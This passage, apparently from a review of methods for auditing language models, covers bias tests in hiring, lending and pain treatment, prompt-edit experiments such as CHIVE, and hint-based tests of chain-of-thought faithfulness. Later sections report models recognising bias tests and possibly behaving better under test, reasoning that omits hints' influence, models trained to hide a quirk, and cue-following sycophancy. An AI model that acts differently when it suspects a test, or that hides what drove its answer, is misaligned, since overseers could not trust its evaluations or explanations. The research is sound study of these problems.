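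As Lukk had found, Black applicants scored higher than white applicants, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending. These gaps were about half of Lukk's 0.09, and each interval excluded zero when taken alone. A small preference may therefore exist, even though neither gap was statistically significant after the correction. It may also depend on the models' settings. When two of the models reasoned before answering, their hiring gap fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

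### What these null results can exclude

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their audit could detect bias by adding disparities of known size, measured in standard deviations, to the triage rankings and trying to recover them.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

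The audit clearly detected the two larger planted disparities. For the two smaller ones, the estimates were close to the planted values, but the intervals included zero. Lukk's ranking penalty would be only about 0.06 on this scale, so the audit would catch a large bias but not one of the size in dispute.

For the smaller effects, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether any difference was smaller than Lukk's own figures of 0.09 rating points and 0.067 ranking places. The first set of hiring rankings was too small to rule out a penalty of that size, so they collected another set four times as large. In the combined data, the estimated gap between Black and white applicants was 0.008 places, and they could rule out a gap larger than 0.052 places, which is below Lukk's 0.067.

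They could not do the same for rankings in lending and triage. The smallest differences they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, well above 0.067, so a penalty of the published size could exist in both fields undetected. For ratings, they report excluding an advantage as large as Lukk's in all three fields, though only narrowly in hiring, where the bound was 0.084 points.

Even the exclusion in hiring is narrower than it appears. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they decided to collect the extra rankings after seeing the first result. Their test also concerned Black applicants, whereas Lukk had found a ranking penalty of 0.067 places for Asian claimants and none for Black claimants.

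The two studies may not conflict. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's charity appeals to their five models, both effects were in the published direction, although the intervals were wide and included zero. Something about the charity appeals may produce the reversal. Allowing ties may also matter, because a model that must rank equal candidates has to favour one of them.

### List position and other effects of the test

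The order of the applications affected the rankings. The first application in a list gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so position may not matter more. But an auditor who always listed the white candidate first could mistake the advantage of being listed first for a preference for white candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the positions to prevent this.

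The order of answer options can matter far more in "decision models", a new kind of software that returns a choice with a probability instead of writing text. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) swapped the first two answer options in questions about stereotypes, which changed between 0 and 72.6% of the answers, depending on the model. They also describe conflicting audits of Jev, a commercial decision model that some companies use to score job candidates. One audit found that swapping pronouns shifted its verdicts about occupations. Another found no demographic effect in 150 scenarios, which it attributed to Jev's tendency to choose the first option and its frequent use of "don't know". A third found that removing the "don't know" option turned those answers into confident stereotypes.

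A flaw in the sampling can also look like bias. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points compared with white ones. The schedule for assigning names had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01 points.

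### When models recognise a test

A model that recognises a bias test might behave better than usual. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore showed each model, in a new session, one of the requests it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. The table gives the share of ranking requests that the models described as tests of fairness or bias.

| The four applications | Multiple choice | In the model's own words |
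|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names signalling different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different, with names signalling different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different, with names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The multiple-choice question overstates how often the models recognize a test, because it suggests the answer. The models chose "fairness test" for 74% of the requests in the last row, even though those requests contained no demographic contrast. The free answers are more informative, although a simple keyword rule scored them. They suggest the models easily recognize an undisguised test but rarely flag a disguised one.

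Models gave tied ranks to every set of matched applications, including those that differed only in a hobby. A tie is also the sensible answer when applications have the same content, so the ties are not evidence that the models were hiding a racial preference. The same may be true of the equal splits in Lukk's study. But ranking matched applications side by side cannot show how a model treats different groups, because a tie reveals no preference either way. This is a reason for the clinic to submit the versions of a message separately, or to mix them with messages about other complaints. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models a request with a single application, no model described it in its own words as a bias test.

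### Pain treatment

In medicine, one review of emergency departments found that Black patients were almost 40% less likely than white patients to receive any painkiller for acute pain. *Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) tested whether language models would repeat this pattern. A clinician wrote 50 cases in which a patient should receive an opioid, along with five others to serve as examples. The researchers varied the patient's race, sex and name and measured the probability that a model would refuse treatment.

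The study tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, both now long out of date. GPT-3's average probability of refusal was highest for Black women, at 26.6%, and lowest for white men, at 24.8%. The difference was less than two percentage points but highly statistically significant, because it was consistent across cases. GPT-2 mostly disadvantaged Asian men.

Yang and colleagues, who compared demographic edits with harmless paraphrases, repeated the GPT-2 experiment. Of 28 comparisons between groups, 5 were significant after correction, and Asian men again fared worst. For 4 of those 5, a paraphrase of the same length also changed the refusal rate significantly, so GPT-2 was evidently sensitive to almost any rewording. This weakens the case for racial bias in GPT-2 but does not disprove it, because the paraphrase effect and the difference between patients can both be real, and the analysis did not test which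 was larger.

Newer models have shown little sign of the original pattern. *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (2024) tested eight later models on the Q-Pain cases and, according to Yang and colleagues, found no significant overall bias. Yang and colleagues also found no significant racial disadvantage in two Qwen3 models.

Young and Matthews ran the largest of these tests in November 2026. They gave six new cases to 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with reasoning switched on or off. Most configurations also received the 50 Q-Pain cases. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment, with the patient's race and sex either stated or suggested by a name. The study compared seven other combinations of race and sex with a white man. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons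 across the whole study. When the correction was applied within each model, six were significant, all favouring Black patients.

The Q-Pain results are strong evidence that pain ratings were nearly equal across groups, with 237 of 238 differences equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The evidence is weaker for how often a model offered an opioid, where 229 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within ten percentage points but only 170 within five. More than half of the configurations tested on these cases offered an opioid to white men at least 95% of the time, which left almost no room for another group to be offered one more often.

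The six new cases also show how one name can create a false finding. The model Gemma 3 seemed to rate other patients' pain slightly higher than white men's. Young and Matthews had used two names for each group, and the gap came almost entirely from one of the white men's names. The other patients scored 0.13 points higher on average than "Greg Baker", but differed from "Todd Walsh" by only 0.01. An auditor who had used only "Greg Baker" might have reported a bias against white men.

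The choice of model affected the recommended treatment far more than the patient's identity did. When race and sex were stated, one model recommended the high opioid dose for white men in 6% of responses and another in 93%. Moving Gemma 3 from a local computer to a commercial service, which also changed its numerical precision and prompt format, raised the share of responses recommending the high dose by about 25 percentage points. A hospital therefore cannot rely on an audit of the same model in a different setup.

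### Medical audits that found differences

Other recent medical audits did find differences, and Young and Matthews summarise several:

| Audit | Result |
|---|---|
| FairMedQA, 12 models | Accuracy differed by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups |
| Purkayastha and colleagues, 6 models | Adding demographic details changed 20.3% of answers to exam questions |
| An earlier triage audit by Young and Matthews, 5 models | Swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9 to 43.8% of answers |
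| Jarrett and colleagues, emergency triage | Psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in priority; race, language and insurance did not |

The second and third audits count every change of answer, whatever its direction. The pain study averages the changes, so opposite changes cancel out. A model can therefore change many individual answers without favouring any group. Rerunning or paraphrasing a prompt also changes answers, so without a baseline, a figure of 20.3% does not show how much of the change is due to the demographic details.

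Instability does not explain FairMedQA's results well, because random changes would not make a model much less accurate for one group than for another. The type of question may matter more. Every Q-Pain case calls for treatment, and many models recommend it almost automatically. A patient's identity can more easily affect the answer to a harder question.

Jarrett and colleagues' results fit the pain study better, since race had no harmful effect in either. The attributes that did matter in their audit are part of a patient's history, and a doctor might reasonably consider some of them. Jarrett and colleagues compared the models' decisions with what happened to the patients, which helps separate reasonable changes from harmful ones.

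Some audits also deliberately search for failures. In a study of palliative care, experts found bias in a third of GPT-4o's responses to prompts written to provoke it. This shows that the model can produce biased advice, but it does not measure how often ordinary users would receive it. Young and Matthews likewise limit their null result to one short, constrained task and do not extend it to the models in general. The triage audits are more relevant than the pain cases to software that sorts patients' messages.

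### Showing a model its own blinded answer

An obvious remedy for bias is to tell the model to ignore race and gender. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested this on 65 yes-or-no decisions adapted from DiscrimEval. It measured the log-odds of "yes" when the prompt stated the person's race and gender and when it left them out. The table shows the average distance between the two, which would be zero if the instruction worked perfectly.

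| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people. Asking a model to disregard the original and judge a redacted version in the same conversation removed the significant group differences, though its answers were still further from the blinded ones than with no instruction.

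Christian and Mazor then let the models send a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of themselves and read its answer. The copy cannot be influenced by a race or gender it does not see. When the researchers supplied the answer to a correctly redacted prompt, both models usually adopted it. This brought their responses closer to the blinded ones than any other method did, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

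The models were less successful when they had to do the redaction themselves. Even when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. In most of its requests to the copy, Qwen left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender. Both models are fairly old, so newer ones may handle the task better.

If the blinded answer is the fair one, an organisation could simply withhold the person's race and gender from the model. Self-blinding is more useful when the same model needs those details for another task, such as writing a letter. Karvonen and Marks instead edited the parts of a model's internal representations that correlate with race and gender, which kept the gaps in their realistic hiring tests below 2.5%. That method requires access to the model's internals, whereas self-blinding also works with a commercial service.

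Redaction can remove too much or too little. A patient's sex may be essential to a diagnosis, so hiding it could lead to worse care. Deleting a patient's name would prevent the clinic's software from reacting to it, but the software could still react to the dialect of the patient's message.

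## Using edits to find the cause of a failure

By reading errors and comparing groups, the clinic has found that its software does worse on messages with a negation and on messages from second-language writers. If many of the 60 misfiled second-language messages leave out small words or put words in an unusual order, the wording itself may be the cause. The clinic can test this by changing the wording, keeping the content the same and running the software again.

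### Rewriting the clinic's messages

A bilingual nurse rewrites all 200 second-language messages in fluent English. Clinicians who don't know which version they are reading confirm that each rewrite should have the same label as the original. The nurse also writes a control version of each message that changes about as many words but keeps the second-language style.

| Version | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Total errors |
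|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Fluent rewrite | 45 of 60 | 7 of 140 | 22 of 200 (11%) |
| Control rewrite | 12 of 60 | 10 of 140 | 58 of 200 (29%) |

The fluent rewrite lowers the error rate by 19 points and the control lowers it by one, so about 18 points are due to fluency rather than the rewriting itself. If fluency made no difference, a split as uneven as 45 to 7 would occur less than once in a million trials. The remaining error rate of 11% is above the fluent writers' 5%, perhaps because the two groups write about different complaints.

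If the clinic had rewritten only the 60 misfiled messages, it would have overestimated the effect. It would have seen 45 corrections and no new errors, so the error rate would have appeared to fall to 7.5%. Even the control rewrite would have appeared to fix a fifth of the errors, because some messages are close to the border between two labels and almost any rewording can change their label. Such a change can only help a message that was misfiled, so to measure the net effect the clinic also has to rewrite the 140 messages that were filed correctly, where a change can only hurt.

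### An early version of the procedure

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) combined the same three steps in *Errudite*, a tool for studying language software. They had surveyed ten papers with manual error analyses and found that each examined only 50 to 200 failures. With *Errudite*, a researcher defines a group of cases by an exact rule, retrieves every case that fits, including those the model got right, and rewrites the cases automatically.

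They demonstrated it on a model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. Asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, the model chose John Debney, who had arranged the 1996 version, instead of Murray Gold. Such errors suggest that the model can identify the right kind of answer, but that other names of that kind lead it to choose the wrong one. The researchers found 192 failures that fitted this description.

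The model's successes made the hypothesis that distractors cause its failures look weaker. The model was right 80% of the time when the answer was a name, date or similar item, and still right 79% of the time when the passage also contained a possible distractor. The researchers then replaced the wrongly chosen words in the 192 failures with a meaningless symbol. The model switched to the right answer in 91 cases, switched to another wrong answer in 56, and chose the symbol in 45. Distractors therefore seem to cause some failures without making the model much worse overall. The count of 91 is probably too high an estimate of those failures, because the researchers edited only failures and had no control edit for comparison.

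*TACRED Revisited* (2020) used the same procedure on models that identify relations between the people and organisations in a sentence.

### CHIVE

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had AI models carry out the whole investigation. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
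2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collects new answers to each version. Another model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
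4. A judge model reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, which picks a random whole number from 0 to `max - 1` and then adds `min`. `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the inputs to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

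Other edits narrowed down the cause. Gemma made the mistake 93% of the time when it saw the function without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code was not responsible. A comment explaining what the inputs did lowered the error rate only to 73%. With the names `upper` and `lower`, the error rate was 57%, which suggests that names implying limits mislead the model even when they are not `max` and `min`.

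The investigator's written explanation is less reliable than the counts. It lists Gemma's reluctance to point out bugs as a refuted hypothesis, yet asking Gemma to look for bugs cut the error rate from 87% to 43%. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong, so they treat only the measured effects of the edits as established.

An investigation costs about $1 to $2 in model fees, so it is practical to run thousands. But with only 30 answers to each version, chance alone can easily shift a rate by 25 percentage points. The researchers therefore counted an edit as effective only if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective if it moved the rate by 15 or less.

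They also filtered the results before using them to evaluate other methods. One filter removed confounded edits, which changed more than one thing, sometimes by accident in a long prompt. Another removed edits that gave a different result when an AI agent redid them from a short description. Each of these two filters removed about a tenth of the cases. A third, much stricter filter removed vague explanations, such as a claim that several story elements together make a model choose a certain name.

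CHIVE does not compare each edit with a matched paraphrase. Repeating the edit in different words partly makes up for this. So do the edits that had no effect, which show that not every change removes the behaviour. But CHIVE selects behaviours that are frequent and have a clear cause, so its results do not show how many failures can be explained this way.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

An explanation of a failure should help someone predict which edits would prevent it. Karvonen and colleagues used this idea to evaluate three tools for interpreting a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. An activation oracle is a second model that answers questions about these numbers, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features.

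Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation with Gemma and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change Gemma's behaviour. Its AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing) was 0.814 without any tool and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 either, and two of them made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions worse. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever linked them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal connection in only 0.6% of cases.

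For behaviours like these, the tools added nothing to a careful reading of the conversation. The information may still be in the model's internals, and better tools might extract it. The study excluded methods that alter the internals, because using them would have come close to running the experiment itself. It also covered only behaviours that a prompt edit can explain. Researchers most need such tools when no edit would settle the question, for example when they suspect that a model behaved well because it recognised a test without mentioning it. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies of models trained to hide a quirk. Still, their failure on cases with a known answer is a reason to be cautious about their results when nobody can check them.

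Karvonen and colleagues also trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own answers. Both improved substantially on new investigations, including some whose prompts came from a different source, and did about as well as Opus 4.8. The training also helped, unevenly, with conversations in which a user had said who they thought was in the wrong. Before training, the smaller model always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where one occurred and 9% of those where none did. The larger model still nearly always predicted no change, and correctly predicted only 11% of the changes that occurred.

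This ability does not seem to come from introspection. A Llama model trained on the same data about the smaller Qwen model predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Training the models to write full explanations was less successful. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and reading them made the strongest models' predictions worse.

### Planting a hint to test stated reasoning

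Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it can mislead an investigator about the cause of an error, because the stated reason may be wrong. In CHIVE's study of a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons first, one prompt asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. After the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

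Most tests of a model's stated reasoning add a known cause of its answer to the prompt. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, a judge checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. By the main judge's count, the reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

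The result depended heavily on the kind of hint and on the judge. The table compares the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with a combination of keyword searches and three other models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
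| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the reasoning does not say the professor's opinion mattered. That probably explains much of the difference in the second row. The wording of the hints may matter too. An earlier evaluation found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Young found 74.8%, but used more explicit hints, a different judge and possibly an updated model.

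Some of the switches may have been due to general sensitivity to rewording, in which case there was no influence that the stated reasoning should have mentioned. Yang and colleagues point out that tests of stated reasoning use the same kind of edit as bias probes and therefore need the same control edits.

Where a hint appears also affects how often models say they are using it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics. The information appeared either in the user's message or, in identical words, in the output of a tool such as an email search. When an answer matched the preference, every model was less likely to have said it had decided to tailor the answer if the information came from the tool. The models also said this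 less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary spelled it out. Because each preference had only two sides, some answers would have matched by chance. The researchers reduced this problem by including only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the information.

Reasoning that leaves out a hint can still be partly accurate. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a short written account has to omit some influences. They tested three small models whose reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of switches. In many of their tests, replacing that reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases, so the written steps sometimes contributed to the result. Sampling more responses also produced more mentions of some hints. One model had a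 nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts. This suggests that the omissions often come from selecting what to include, but it is little help to an investigator who has only the response that went wrong.

### Causes that act together or replace one another

Editing one feature at a time can mislead when two features interact. In the `randomNum` case, the investigator also renamed each input separately. The table shows how often Gemma misstated the range.

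| | Second input called `min` | Second input renamed |
|---|---|---|
| First input called `max` | 87% | 7% |
| First input renamed | 17% | 3% |

Renaming the first input lowers the error rate by 70 points, and renaming the second lowers it by 80. These reductions add up to far more than 87, so the two names cannot be causing separate sets of errors. Most of the errors are caused by the two names together, and changing either name prevents them.

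The clinic's two leads may also interact. Among fluent writers, messages with a negation have an error rate 17 points higher than those without. Among messages without a negation, the rate is 23 points higher for second-language writers. If the two differences added up, second-language messages with a negation would have an error rate of about 42%. The measured rate is 50%, but 40 messages are too few to tell whether the difference is real. The clinic could find out by testing four versions of each message, with fluent and non-fluent wording, each with and without the negation. It can often remove a negation without changing the meaning, for instance by replacing "the pain has not gone" with "I still have the pain".

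Single edits can also miss a cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two children who each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Similarly, a patient's message might contain a misspelled symptom and a negation, either of which is enough to make the clinic's software mislabel it. Correcting only the spelling or rewording only the negation would not fix the label. Some of the 15 errors that remained after the fluent rewrite may be of this kind.

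Mueller wrote mainly about experiments on the internal parts of models, but his advice also applies to prompts. An investigator should try removing suspected causes together, and adding a suspected cause where it was absent. If adding the misspelling to a correctly filed message makes the software misfile it, the misspelling is enough to cause an error with that message.

Failures of AI agents raise a similar problem because an agent can often recover in several ways. *DoVer* (2025) therefore allows for several guesses about where an agent went wrong. It turns each guess into an edit to the agent's messages, then reruns the task from that point. A successful repair shows that changing a step can rescue the task, but not that this step was the only cause.

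The rerun may also succeed by luck. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), four of five models did no better on objective questions when asked to revise their answers than when asked to answer afresh, and the fifth did slightly worse. Investigators should compare an edited run with a rerun without the edit. *Repair or Resample?* also compares edits at a suspicious step with edits at a random step and at the last step. However, the instruction for the suspicious step describes the evidence of a problem as well, while the other two only tell the agent to check its work. If the edit at the suspicious step does better, the reason could be the extra information rather than the choice of step.

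### Causes inside the model and in its training

The clinic's experiment shows that second-language wording causes many of this software's errors on these messages. Another product, or an updated version of this one, might respond differently. The experiment also doesn't show what happens inside the software, which may be misinterpreting the symptoms or giving them less weight.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave models four kinds of misleading cue, including a user's guess at the answer and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. In three of the five models tested, resetting just eight attention heads (small components that carry information from one part of a text to another) reversed 69 to 92% of the answers that the cues had changed, across all four kinds of cue. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. An investigator who could only edit prompts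 would find four separate causes and miss the mechanism they share. This finding applies mainly to multiple-choice questions, since the same heads played only a modest part when models answered freely.

It was also hard to guess from the models' behaviour how training had produced it. Gupta and colleagues found that the relevant heads already existed before a model had any training as an assistant. About 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests, none containing a misleading cue, were enough to make a Llama model follow cues in a chat as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. This suggests that models can come to follow a user's guess without being rewarded for agreement. A later stage of training then strengthened the effect in 12 of 13 comparisons.

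The researchers could trace this history because the developers of some models had released versions from successive stages of training. To test whether particular training data caused a behaviour, an experimenter has to change the data. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) did this and showed that such changes can alter the behaviour a cue produces. The clinic cannot change the training data of software it has bought, but the developer could train one version with extra messages from second-language writers and another with the same number of extra messages from fluent writers, then test both on the 200 originals and their rewrites.
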